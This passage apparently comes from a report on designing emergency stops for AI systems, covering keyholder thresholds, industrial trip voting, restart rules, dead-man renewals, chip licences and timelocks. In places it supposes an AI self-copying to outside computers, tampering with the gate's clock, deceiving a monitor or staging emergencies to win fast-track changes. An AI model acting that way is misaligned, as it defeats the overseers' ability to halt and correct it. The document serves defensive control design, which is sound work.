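The matched threshold of three minimizes expected harm only if a failed stop is less than about eight times as harmful as a false one. For an AI that is copying itself to outside computers, a failed stop is probably far worse than eight unnecessary outages, so on these numbers a developer should choose two approvals over three. The matching rule keeps the keyholders' powers consistent with one another, but it doesn't account for the harm their mistakes cause.

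These results depend most on p, the chance that a keyholder signs in a real emergency. If p is 50% instead of 70%, the break-even ratio between one approval and two falls from about 1,800 to about 120. If p is 90%, the ratio rises to about a million, because it is very rare for exactly one of seven such keyholders to sign. Making emergencies ten times rarer raises the ratio only tenfold.

An average p can also hide the cases in which a low threshold matters. Suppose each keyholder signs 70% of the time in the nine out of ten emergencies that are obvious, but only 10% of the time in the tenth, which is hard to recognize. The average falls only to 64%, but the ratio drops to about 160. A one-approval stop is mainly useful in emergencies that few keyholders can see or respond to. A later section weighs the arguments for giving one party that power.

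The calculation also assumes that p stays the same when s changes. It might not, because people who know that anyone can press a button may leave it to somebody else. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes an extreme case from February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. One accident among strangers is weak evidence about trained keyholders with a duty to respond, but unannounced drills should still test a one-person stop separately, because having seven people who could trigger it does not guarantee that one of them will.

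Another assumption is that mistaken signatures add up if they fall in the same year, even months apart. A developer can avoid this by making each stop signature expire after a day. Two independent mistakes would then have to fall within a day of each other, which reduces the chance of a false two-of-seven stop from 0.2% to about 0.001% per year. Expiry would not help against a forged incident report that convinced several keyholders in the same hour. If the report fooled all seven, no threshold would prevent the false stop.

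The harm from a false stop also varies, and a malicious stop may do much more harm than an accidental one. In a forum thread titled *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, a blockchain developer warns that an adversary could time a pause to severely harm a particular party. The developer proposes requiring two signatures and keeping two signers always on call.

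Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that disconnecting one chip is very different from disconnecting a whole data center, and that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage. This is a reason to require more approvals for broader stops. If a failed stop does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary shutdown of the whole system, a full shutdown should need two approvals, based on the numbers in the table. If unnecessarily suspending a single account does a hundredth as much harm as an unnecessary full shutdown, and the suspension would be enough to end the emergency, the ratio of harms rises to 10,000 and one approval should be enough.

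### Voting in industrial safety systems

Engineers at refineries and chemical plants have faced this choice for decades. They use safety instrumented systems, in which sensors detect a dangerous condition, a controller called a logic solver interprets the signals, and valves or switches shut the process down. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches to these systems. Engineers call a shutdown a trip, a false stop a spurious trip, and a failed stop a failure on demand. They write "2oo3", or two-out-of-three, for a system that trips when at least two of its three channels indicate a dangerous condition.

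The simplified formulas for failure on demand assume that a channel fails unnoticed at a rate of λ per year and that engineers test it every T years. At a time t after the last test, the chance that it has failed is about λt, which averages λT/2 over the interval. A 1oo2 system fails to trip only if both channels have failed. The chance of that is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3. A 2oo2 system fails to trip if either channel has failed, so its average chance of failure is twice that of one channel, or λT. A 2oo3 system fails to trip if any two channels have failed. There are three such pairs, so its average chance of failure is 3 × (λT)²/3, or (λT)².

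A 2oo2 system is better than a 1oo2 system at avoiding spurious trips. If each channel gives f false signals per year, a 1oo2 system trips falsely 2f times per year, because either channel can trip it. A 2oo2 system trips falsely only if the second channel gives a false signal before someone has repaired the first. An article in the *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) of PTQ, a refining industry magazine, compares the schemes with these formulas and the following example. It gives the formulas only as an explanation, since real calculations need more detail.

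| Voting scheme | Failure on demand | In the example | Spurious trips per year | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λT/2 | 1% | f | 0.01 |
| 1oo2 | (λT)²/3 | 0.013% | 2f | 0.02 |
| 2oo2 | λT | 2% | 2f² / (3f + 2/T) | 0.0001 |
| 2oo3 | (λT)² | 0.04% | 6f² / (5f + 2/T) | 0.0003 |

Adding a second channel that can trip the plant alone (1oo2) makes failure on demand 75 times rarer but doubles the spurious trips. Requiring both channels to agree (2oo2) makes spurious trips 100 times rarer but doubles the failures on demand. Requiring any two of three channels to agree (2oo3) does much better than a single channel on both measures. According to PTQ, however, it does not beat 1oo2 on failure on demand or 2oo2 on spurious trips.

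Three channels are enough for plants because sensors are much more dependable than people. Each channel in the example fails to respond 1% of the time. If three keyholders each respond 70% of the time, a stop that needs two of them would fail in 22% of emergencies.

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives a general rule that links the two kinds of failure. A system that trips when M of N channels signal avoids a spurious trip as long as at least N − M + 1 channels don't signal falsely. In a two-out-of-five (2oo5) system, for example, four sensors must not give a false reading. For a three-of-seven stop, the number is five, which is also the act threshold. Under the matching rule, an action needs five keyholders to approve it and can continue as long as five refrain from stopping it.

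Common causes weaken the benefit of extra channels, as they do for keyholders. Engineers often assume that a fraction β of all failures hits every channel at once. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (61508 Association, 2024) lists the fuller formulas from the international standard IEC 61508. In these, the part due to independent failures is three times as large for 2oo3 as for 1oo2, but the common-cause part is the same for both. If β is 5%, the simplified failure rates in the example rise to about 0.06% for 1oo2 and 0.09% for 2oo3, and the choice between them matters much less than the common causes they share.

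Engineers also set a separate voting rule for each stage of a shutdown. In one of Ye's examples, a heater has three pressure sensors in a 2oo3 arrangement, one logic solver, and two valves on the same pipe. Two sensors must agree before the plant trips, but either valve can stop the flow if the other sticks. An AI developer could copy this by requiring three of seven keyholders to approve a stop, then sending the command to two independent mechanisms, such as one that revokes the AI's credentials and one that cuts its servers' power. Either should be able to halt the AI alone. The single logic solver is the weak point in Ye's example, and the gate is the equivalent weak point in the AI system, because if it crashes, even all seven signatures can't trigger a stop.

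*Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), by the process safety consultancy Kenexis, advises weighing the required level of safety against the rate and consequences of spurious trips. Some of those consequences are dangerous. Ye warns that frequent spurious trips undermine operators' trust in the safety function, so they may bypass it temporarily or permanently. Each unnecessary shutdown also requires people to investigate and restart the process, giving them more chances to make mistakes. An AI developer who has a false stop every few months might also be tempted to disable the stop command, which would leave no working stop in the next emergency. Another international standard, IEC 61511, requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips for each safety function. AI developers could set the same kind of limit before they choose s.

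### Stopping, resetting and restarting

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency stop standard known as ISO 13850, requires that a single human action be enough to stop a machine. The stop must override all other functions and stay in force until someone deliberately resets it. Resetting must not start the machine. The operator has to give a separate start command, which must have no effect before the reset.

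Each step gives people a chance to notice that something is still wrong. iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the standard, adds that instructions must tell users to inspect the machine before they reset it. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, explains in *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* that where several machines work together, a control center cannot reset the stop remotely. Someone has to remove the hazard, then reset the stop at the button that triggered it.

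ISO also requires designers to make the stop safe enough that a person can press the button without first considering the effects, which makes it reasonable to let one person stop a machine. The standard excludes machines whose risks an emergency stop would not reduce. Stopping an AI that only writes code in a test environment is probably much like stopping an ordinary machine. If the AI is managing a power grid, an abrupt stop may itself be dangerous, so the keyholders have to consider the effects first.

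Applied to the seven keyholders, the standard suggests that a stop should cancel all pending approvals. Otherwise, the AI could restart immediately after a reset, using five signatures collected before the stop. The gate should require new signatures on a restart command that identifies the stop it is meant to end.

A stop gives its supporters more power when a restart needs more approvals. Suppose three of seven keyholders stop the AI and the other four disagree. If a restart needs four approvals, the four can reverse the stop at once. If it needs five, they have to persuade one of the three. In general, with n keyholders, a group just large enough to stop the AI can keep it stopped if the stop and restart thresholds add up to at least n + 1. Thresholds of three and five add up to eight, so the three can veto a restart as long as they all keep refusing.

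With a stop threshold of two and a restart threshold of five, two of seven keyholders can halt the AI, but the other five can overrule them. The two gain time to present their evidence but cannot keep the AI off forever, which removes much of the objection to a low stop threshold. A false stop lasts only as long as it takes to find five keyholders willing to restart the AI. The two could sign another stop as soon as the AI is running again, but stop powers that expire, covered in a later section, can prevent this.

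A high restart threshold is easier to tolerate than a high stop threshold because a delayed restart only prolongs the outage. Under the earlier assumptions, the missing signatures usually arrive within another ten minutes. But if three keyholders have died and nobody can replace their keys, the AI can never restart. The developer has to check whether staying off is acceptable for the service the AI provides.

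### Pause guardians

Blockchain lending services have built the difference between stopping and restarting into their software. In Compound, one of the best-known, programs hold users' deposits and make loans automatically, and an administrator can change the rules. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2019) audited an update that made such changes wait in a public queue for at least two days, so that users who disliked a change could withdraw their money first. The delay also kept honest administrators from reacting quickly to a serious bug, so Compound created a "pause guardian", a role that can immediately suspend certain functions, including new deposits and borrowing. The guardian normally cannot stop users from withdrawing deposits or repaying loans.

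In the version that OpenZeppelin first reviewed, the guardian could also lift a pause. Compound then removed that power and left it to the administrator, whose commands must go through the two-day queue. A guardian who pauses by mistake or out of malice cannot undo it, and a pause lifted through the queue lasts at least two days. The design allows longer false stops so that nobody can hastily restart a program with a bug.

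People can profit from abusing a power that only lets them stop things. OpenZeppelin gives the example of liquidation, the forced sale of a borrower's collateral when it no longer adequately covers the loan. A guardian who had loans could make risky bets, then pause liquidation if the market moved against them. The auditors suggested weighing this danger against being unable to pause during an attack that exploited liquidation. Similarly, a keyholder who had bet against an AI developer's shares might profit from a false stop.

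The auditors also found that a malicious guardian might be able to block their own replacement. The administrator had to propose a successor, who then had to accept, and the old guardian could name someone else before the successor accepted. Compound fixed this by letting only the administrator assign the role. A developer who lets two keyholders stop an AI should likewise make sure that those two don't control who takes over their keys.

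According to Gauntlet's *Guide to protocol risk controls*, services that use versions of Compound's voting software also have one-way guardians, who can block functions but cannot restore them. Restoring them takes an ordinary governance decision. Compound itself has since changed the arrangement. According to *Governance*, the documentation for Compound's third version, both the guardian and the main governing body may use a single command that switches functions on or off, so the guardian can resume what it has paused.

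Other blockchain projects still make stopping easier than restarting. Gearbox's *Pausable/Unpausable admin* recommends requiring several signatures to resume, but allows a single-key account to pause for speed. Base's *Pause activity* separates the two roles so that more people can hold the power to stop than the power to resume. In Euler's *Pause and Upgradability*, two security monitoring firms and a group of the developer's own signers can each pause the service alone, but only the developer's group can lift the pause. After a false alarm, the group restores the previous state directly, while fixing a real flaw requires a software change, which is subject to a delay. The decision to resume therefore rests with the developer, who may have a financial reason to hurry.

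A guardian can also be a quorum, so absent signers can again be a problem. Compound's guardian is a group of community members that needs several signatures to act. A proposal to Compound's voters set out stricter procedures for the group, partly to keep all its signers active.

AI rules so far contain little about restarts. Perez surveyed forty AI governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specified when operation may resume. Developers and governments have had to negotiate the conditions. After a US government order on 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all users. The government had pointed to a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Perez reports that Anthropic restored access in stages, and that Fable 5 returned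 worldwide on 1 July, after the company trained a filter that blocked the method. The repair mattered more than the number of people who agreed to the restart. A restart command for the seven keyholders could include a description of the fault, the repair and the test results, so that their signatures cover the evidence as well as the decision.

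## What should the system do when no keyholder answers?

Even when any one of seven keyholders can stop the system, one of them has to send the command. A dead-man switch covers the case where nobody does, because it triggers automatically when an expected signal from people fails to arrive. Its designer chooses the signal, the interval within which it must arrive, a grace period for warnings and late answers, and the default action, which for an AI would usually be a halt.

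### Trains with nobody at the controls

Railways treated silence as a warning long before they had electronics. Perez quotes an 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway on what drivers had to do when their train set off a small explosive charge on the rail. They had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

Later devices applied the same logic to the driver. On Sydney's Tangara trains, the driver had to hold a pedal in its middle position or keep a handle twisted; otherwise the emergency brakes came on. On 31 January 2003, a Tangara driver had a cardiac arrest shortly after leaving Waterfall station. According to Research Data Australia's summary of the inquiry's findings, the weight of the driver's legs kept the pedal in position. The train accelerated at full power and overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h, killing the driver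 and six passengers.

The railway had known about the flaw for years. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* records that an instructor reported it in 1988, and that the manufacturer conceded in 1991 that a driver heavier than 115 kg could in theory hold the pedal that way. The driver at Waterfall weighed about 118 kg. Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose. Investigators found wear marks consistent with wedging a flag handle against the pedal in all 30 cars they checked for it.

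A vigilance device detects activity instead of pressure. If the driver does nothing for a set time, it shows a light, then sounds an alarm, then applies the brakes. An analysis for the Waterfall inquiry concluded that such a device would have prevented the accident. The US rule, as published by FindLaw, sets the interval in seconds at roughly 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, which gives 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph. In both cases the train covers two-thirds of a mile, so the rule effectively limits how far a train can go unattended. The interval for an AI should likewise depend on how much harm it could do before the next check.

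Automatic signals can also defeat a vigilance device. In 2014 two freight trains collided at Hoxie, Arkansas, killing two people, after the crew of one had fallen asleep. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* found that an automatic horn sequencer had kept the alertness device from working, because sounding the horn normally counts as a sign that the driver is awake. A keyholder who writes a script to sign every routine request creates the same problem, because the signatures keep arriving after the keyholder has stopped paying attention or died.

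### Permission that expires

In the running example, the developer can add a dead-man switch by making the AI's permission to run expire. Each week the gate sends the seven keyholders a renewal to sign. If at least five sign, the AI may run for another week. Otherwise the permission lapses and the gate halts the AI.

The AI now stops if keyholders are absent, refuse to sign or cannot agree. The four keyholders who could not halt the self-copying AI without a fifth signature could now halt it by withholding their own. Any three could do the same, because three are enough to block a quorum. If three keyholders die, the AI halts at the end of the week instead of running on with no valid way to stop it.

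If the system halts whenever a renewal fails, some halts will be unwanted. Suppose each keyholder has an independent 95% chance of being reachable in a given week, and signs if reached. A renewal fails if three or more are unreachable, which happens 0.376% of the time, or once in about 266 renewals. With 52 renewals a year, the chance of at least one unwanted halt is 1 − 0.99624⁵², or about 18%.

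If a grace period lets the AI keep running until two renewals in a row are missed, this chance falls to about 0.07% a year. If a renewal fails with probability f, the developer asks for R renewals a year, and the AI halts after m misses in a row, the expected number of unwanted halts per year is roughly R × fᵐ, as long as f is small. But a longer grace period also delays the halt when the keyholders have a good reason not to answer.

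| Renewal rule | Longest the AI can run after its last renewal | Chance of an unwanted halt per year |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly, halt after one miss | 7 days | 18% |
| Weekly, halt after two misses | 14 days | 0.07% |
| Daily, halt after one miss | 1 day | 75% |
| Daily, halt after two misses | 2 days | 0.5% |
| Daily, halt after three misses | 3 days | 0.002% |

Daily renewal looks better on both counts in the table, but the comparison is not reliable. Three missed days halt the AI sooner than one missed week and almost never happen by chance, but only if people are as easy to reach in a day as in a week, and if missing one day doesn't make them more likely to miss the next. Someone in hospital on Monday will probably miss Tuesday and Wednesday as well.

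Weekly renewals have the same weakness over longer absences. With one seat vacant, a renewal fails about once in 31 weeks rather than once in 266. The yearly chance of an unwanted halt rises to 82% without a grace period and to about 5% with a grace period. An event that prevents all keyholders from responding for two weeks, occurring once in twenty years, also adds about 5% a year, roughly seventy times the figure in the table. Grace periods therefore protect well against a missed message but do little when a keyholder dies or an outage is long.

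The developer can avoid some of the delay by treating a refusal differently from silence. If three keyholders sign a refusal, the gate can no longer receive five approvals, so it can halt the AI at once. This rule is equivalent to a three-of-seven stop command. The grace period then applies only when keyholders don't answer, because their silence could mean a deliberate objection or a flat battery.

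Renewal can't replace the active stop command in a fast emergency, because an AI that can do serious damage in an hour may have up to a week before its deadline. Renewal is a backstop for when the active stop fails, since nothing would otherwise limit how long the AI keeps running. The AI can run past its deadline only if five keyholders sign a renewal or somebody has tampered with the gate or its clock.

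Weekly signing also gives the developer 364 observations a year of whether keyholders can find and use their keys, more than four times as many as monthly drills would. It cannot replace unannounced drills, though. After fifty uneventful renewals, a keyholder may sign the next one without reading the attached report. Any three keyholders can also threaten to let the AI lapse unless the others concede an unrelated point.

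### Licences for AI chips

Several researchers have proposed making AI chips require a renewable licence to run. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could deliver as firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Each licence is a file that names one chip, carries an identification number and allows a set number of clock cycles, 10¹⁵ in Petrie's example. A chip running at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second would use that up in six to eight days. The chip checks the regulator's signature, records the identification number so that nobody can reuse the licence, and counts down the cycles as it works. At zero it stops computing until it receives another licence.

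Petrie suggests that one regulator could sign the licences, or that a valid licence could need signatures from, say, two-thirds of several regulators. Chip manufacturers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because denying one to a customer would bring them bad publicity. Owners could also stockpile licences. An owner who has saved four unused weekly licences can run the chip for four weeks after the regulators stop issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they grant more.

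Firmware gives an attacker with physical access a single place to break in. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes thousands of small "security blocks" spread across each chip. Every block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and works as its own dead-man switch:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
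2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authorizer.
3. The authorizer signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation subtracts one, and at zero the block halts the logic it controls.

The design shuts a chip down when no new licence arrives, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. An old licence won't work because it carries an old random number. To free the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

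Petrie leaves open who the authorizer should be, mentioning national regulators or the members of an international agreement, but recommends that several independent parties share control of the signing keys. If seven governments held the keys under a five-of-seven rule, any three could shut down every licensed chip by not signing.

Other proposals vary in what a licence covers. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a national regulator or treaty body grants each chip a budget of calculations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tying renewal to conditions, such as the chip reporting its location or activity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would require licences for certain activities, such as very large training runs, and grant them to developers who have passed an audit. *Domestic frontier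 AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would require several signatures to start a frontier training run, and compares this to distributing a veto. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions a milder form, in which an outside verifier can see how chips are being used but cannot refuse a licence.

Only some of these would stop an AI that is already running. A lapsed licence for large training runs would not stop a finished model, which can cause harm without further training. A lapsed licence for all use of a chip would stop the model and everything else running on that chip. Petrie suggests that later designs could license specific models or workloads, which would make the stop more precise but place more demands on the hardware.

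Very little of this exists. Wired (2024) reported that Nvidia's AI chips already contained secure cryptographic modules, and that the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security had used a similar module in an Intel processor to demonstrate how to restrict unauthorized use of a model. Petrie (2024) estimated that a proof of concept for the firmware version would take about three months. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated the readiness of hardware controls on chip use "Low", a grade they give to technology without working prototypes. The April 2026 review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described hardware-embedded enforcement as largely theoretical. The 2025 design also needs new chips, which take years to develop and longer to replace the old ones.

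NVIDIA, the largest manufacturer of AI chips, objects to building off-switches into chips at all. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip from 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Even some advocates of chip regulation avoid off-switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends a US proposal to verify where advanced chips are, partly on the ground that it prohibits kill switches. NVIDIA's worry about centralized weak points is fair, because a thief with the authorizer's key could license any chip, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie proposes sharing control of the key and keeping backups in different places, but each extra backup weakens the protection against theft that shared control provides, because it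 is another copy to steal.

### When a halt does harm

A dead-man switch needs a default that is safe to reach by accident. Engineers call the condition in which a halted system does no further harm a safe state, and it may differ from losing power. Perez uses chemical plants to explain why. A running plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and an abrupt halt can cause the runaway reaction or toxic gas release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Engineers therefore work out the safe state and the order of the steps in advance. Many plants shut down automatically when they lose power or a control signal, but only because engineers designed the valves to move to the right positions without either.

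A safe state also has to last, and it may not if it depends on a machine that must keep running. In July 2013 a freight train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil was parked for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air leaked away, and the train, which had been stationary for hours, rolled into the town, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people.

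Halting an AI that runs an essential service may leave a similar problem behind. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the AI would not restore the water right away, because the plants would need days to recover. If the AI were instead running the plants well, a halt caused by three keyholders missing a renewal could put them at risk. Losing such plants is a realistic danger. In early September 2026, a bacterial bloom in the sea shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. An 18% yearly chance of an unwanted halt may be tolerable for an AI that writes code, but hardly for one that runs desalination plants.

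Activity that an AI started can also continue after the AI is halted. It may have scheduled tasks on other computers or sent instructions that other programs will carry out later. Somebody has to find and cancel these.

### Cutting the line

Under an ordinary stop command, a person or an AI that blocks the keyholders' messages keeps the AI running. If the AI instead needs renewed permission to keep running, the same attack eventually shuts it down. This is an advantage if the main danger is an AI that evades control, because it would shut itself down by isolating its keyholders. But if the main danger is sabotage, renewal is a weakness, because a rival company, a hostile state or a criminal demanding ransom could halt the AI without stealing any keys. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists, among its open questions about off-switches, how to keep a misaligned AI from using one to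 shut off other AI activities.

Petrie's countermeasure is to let licences last for days, so the authorizer has time to restore contact by another route, such as a satellite link or a courier carrying a storage device. The weekly rule with one tolerated miss works the same way. An attacker has to block renewals for 7 to 14 days, depending on when the attack begins, and in that time the keyholders could travel to the gate in person. But each extra day also lets a dangerous AI run for another day after its keyholders fall silent. Adding a second independent channel is better than extending the licence because it makes sabotage harder without delaying the shutdown.

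Attackers can also target the switch itself. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. According to Perez, its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and the investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. If the gate's clock runs on a computer that the AI can reach, the AI could turn the clock back so that the gate never registers a missed renewal. The gate and its clock should therefore run on separate hardware that the AI cannot reach.

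### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, a dead-man switch whose default was to act. It was meant to launch a retaliatory nuclear strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders. According to a 1993 newspaper account quoted in The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*, officials would switch the system on in a crisis by sending a coded message. If sensors then detected a nuclear attack on Moscow and the links to top commanders broke, the system would signal special rockets, which would fly for about half an hour and relay the launch order to the missile force by radio. Blair (1993) describes a 1984 test in which one such rocket passed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched from its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

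Writers disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. For years, experts said it needed no human decision. A 2012 West Hawaii Today column about Valery Yarynich, the colonel assigned to perfect it, calls it "partially automatic" and says it went on combat duty in 1985. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* places three duty officers in its bunker.

On any of these accounts, silence alone was not enough to start a war. The system also needed an earlier activation and physical signs of an attack, and perhaps the consent of the officers on duty, so a broken radio link in peacetime should have had no effect. A default action that can do more harm should require more evidence besides silence. A switch that halts a train can be much simpler, because a needless stop causes a delay of a few minutes.

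A developer could apply this to an AI that runs a water supply by having the gate cut it off only if the keyholders are silent and an independent monitor also reports abnormal behavior. Unwanted halts would become much rarer. But an AI able to deceive the monitor could keep running without any keyholder's approval, which renewal was meant to prevent.

### Falling back in stages

For essential services, a better default is to shut down gradually. Machinery standards already distinguish between cutting power immediately and bringing a machine to a controlled stop before cutting power. Perez gives another example from the London Underground, where pulling the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. If the train is between stations, it keeps moving and the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

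With weekly renewals and one tolerated miss, the seven keyholders' AI could lose its permissions in this order:

| Days since the last valid renewal | What the gate allows |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | All approved work |
| 7 to 10 | Finishing current tasks but starting no new ones, while the gate alerts keyholders through every available channel |
| 10 to 14 | Essential services only, with narrower access, while staff prepare to take over |
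| After 14 | Nothing; staff or simpler control systems run the services |

The gate should first remove the permissions that an AI could most easily misuse or that would help it escape the later stages, such as permission to move money or rent computers. The gate has to do this itself, by revoking passwords and closing connections, because asking the AI to restrict its own activity would make the fallback depend on the system it is supposed to control. An AI that only writes code in a test environment doesn't need the middle stages and can halt on day seven.

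The people affected need to know which stage the system is in. When passengers in a smoke-filled train at Holland Park station in London pulled the alarm in 2013 and saw no response, about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked, but nobody had told them. Hospital staff or plant operators who see an AI service slow down on day eight could also start improvising if nobody has explained why.

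The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but as Perez points out, it does not define that state. The developer has to define it for each service and then practice reaching it. In a planned exercise, staff would run the water plant without the AI for a day or more. If they can't, it is not yet safe to let the last stage in the table start when no keyholder answers, and the developer should fix that before giving the AI the job.

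## How do time delays and fallback keys help or hinder an emergency stop?

With renewable permission, the AI loses powers as time passes without an answer. A designer can also make the keyholders' powers depend on time. An approved action can take effect after a delay, the remaining keyholders can gain power after a long silence, and the power to stop the AI can expire. The first two use a timelock, a rule that a command or key takes effect only after a set time.

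### Delaying an action

Suppose the gate holds every action for twenty minutes after the fifth approval, while a stop needs three approvals and takes effect at once. Any three keyholders can then halt the AI before the action begins. If 70% of keyholders respond within ten minutes and 91% within twenty, as assumed earlier, the chance that fewer than three respond falls from 2.9% after ten minutes to about 0.01% after twenty. The delay helps only if keyholders also notice that something is wrong.

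Voters at Compound, the lending service with the pause guardian, approved an update called Proposal 62 by 729,781 votes to none. Nobody noticed in time that the update contained an error, and it took effect on 29 September 2021. The error let some users claim far too much COMP, a token that Compound pays out as a reward.

The delay meant to protect users then slowed the repair. According to Tally Newsletter, any change took seven days, including a review period, a vote and a timelock. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reports that, within hours of the discovery, a community member filed Proposal 63 to switch off the rewards temporarily. The member canceled it on 6 October, after the vote, because it would have broken other services that claim COMP automatically. Proposal 64, which corrected the error, took effect on 8 October, nine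 days after the faulty update.

On the first night, The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) quoted Compound's developers as saying that users' deposits were safe. The faulty program held 280,000 COMP at that point, but it kept receiving more from a reserve while the repair was pending. By mid-October, Compound Digest counted about 363,000 wrongly claimed tokens, and users had returned 163,000 of them. Shortly before the repair, Tally Newsletter valued the missing tokens at around $60 million.

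Tally Newsletter suggests a fast track for urgent changes, with a shorter delay but a higher approval threshold. In the running example, an action with five approvals could wait, while one with six could go ahead at once. Six of the seven keyholders would sign within twenty minutes about 87% of the time. However, a fast track gives a dishonest keyholder, or an AI that wants a particular change, a reason to stage an emergency.

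The safer design keeps the delay on repairs and ensures that a stop can limit the damage in the meantime. Compound's guardian could suspend borrowing immediately, but disabling reward claims required a vote. An immediate stop to claims would have meant nine days without rewards instead of nine days of losses. The gate treats a software update for an AI as an action, so the update has to wait too. The developer can accept that delay only if the halted AI is in a safe state.

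Having no delay can be worse. In September 2026, Liquid, the Bitcoin payment network with the 11-of-15 rule, lost about 4,000 bitcoin, worth some $320 million, although nobody had stolen a signing key. Narula (2026) explains that the attackers used a software error to create Liquid's version of bitcoin out of nothing, then exchanged it for real bitcoin. The signers' computers checked that the attackers had given up a matching amount and that the money was going to an approved address. Both checks passed, so the computers approved the withdrawal of almost all the bitcoin in the network.

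Narula points out that more signers running the same check would not have helped. A delay on very large withdrawals might have helped, because a person would probably have questioned a withdrawal that nearly emptied the network. The attackers returned 3,400 bitcoin, but users still could not withdraw their money on 18 September. For an AI, the delay should likewise grow with the size of the action and how hard it is to undo.

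### Lowering the threshold after a silence

A time delay can also let trustees reach a quorum after losing a member. Suppose three trustees share control under a three-of-three rule that becomes two-of-three after 90 days without a signature. One way to program this is to require three approvals out of four, with the fourth granted automatically once the 90 days have passed. Until then, all three trustees have to sign. Afterwards, any two are enough.

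In the earlier election example, this rule would make permanent failures as rare as under a fixed two-of-three rule, but in about 5.8% of elections the result would arrive three months late. That delay is acceptable for a scholarly association but too long for a keyholder trying to stop an AI.

Every new signature has to restart the clock, or the threshold will fall while all the trustees are still active. Liquid's emergency keys depend on such restarts. Blockstream's *How does the Liquid Federation's multisig work?* describes the arrangement before a later redesign. Under the 11-of-15 rule, five absent signers could freeze all the money, so Blockstream, the company that developed Liquid, holds three emergency keys. Any two can move money whose timelock has run out. A new deposit starts with a 28-day timelock, which the signers' computers keep renewing. If the network stops, the emergency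 keys can reach the oldest deposits after 7 days and everything after 28.

In June 2020 these emergency keys became usable while the network was running normally. The signing hardware and the servers had different timelock settings, so some renewals came shortly after the deadline (Back, 2020, *Patching the Liquid Timelock Issue*). Nobody used the emergency keys, but for 40 minutes one company could have used two keys it held to move 870 bitcoin that should have needed 11 of 15 signers. CoinDesk valued the bitcoin at about $8 million.

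Blockstream had known about the fault but postponed the repair while the sums were small. Then pandemic lockdowns kept people away from the signing hardware, which they can only update by hand. In July, the company worked around the fault by renewing the timelocks earlier, but this also meant the emergency keys would start working 7 days after a stoppage instead of 14.

A faulty clock could make a fallback key usable too early. A developer can limit the harm by giving fallback keys the power to stop the AI and nothing else, so that the worst result is a false stop. The gate should also alert every keyholder whenever a fallback key becomes usable, since an unexpected alert would reveal the faulty clock.

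### Ethereum's inactivity leak

The Ethereum blockchain keeps its threshold fixed and gradually reduces the weight of absent voters. Its voters are computers called validators, whose votes count in proportion to the money they have deposited. A block of transactions becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the total deposits have voted for it, so no block can become final while validators with more than a third of the deposits are offline. When that happens, the network takes money from absent validators' deposits, slowly at first and then faster, until the active validators hold two-thirds of what remains. eth2book's *Part 2* describes this mechanism, called the inactivity leak.

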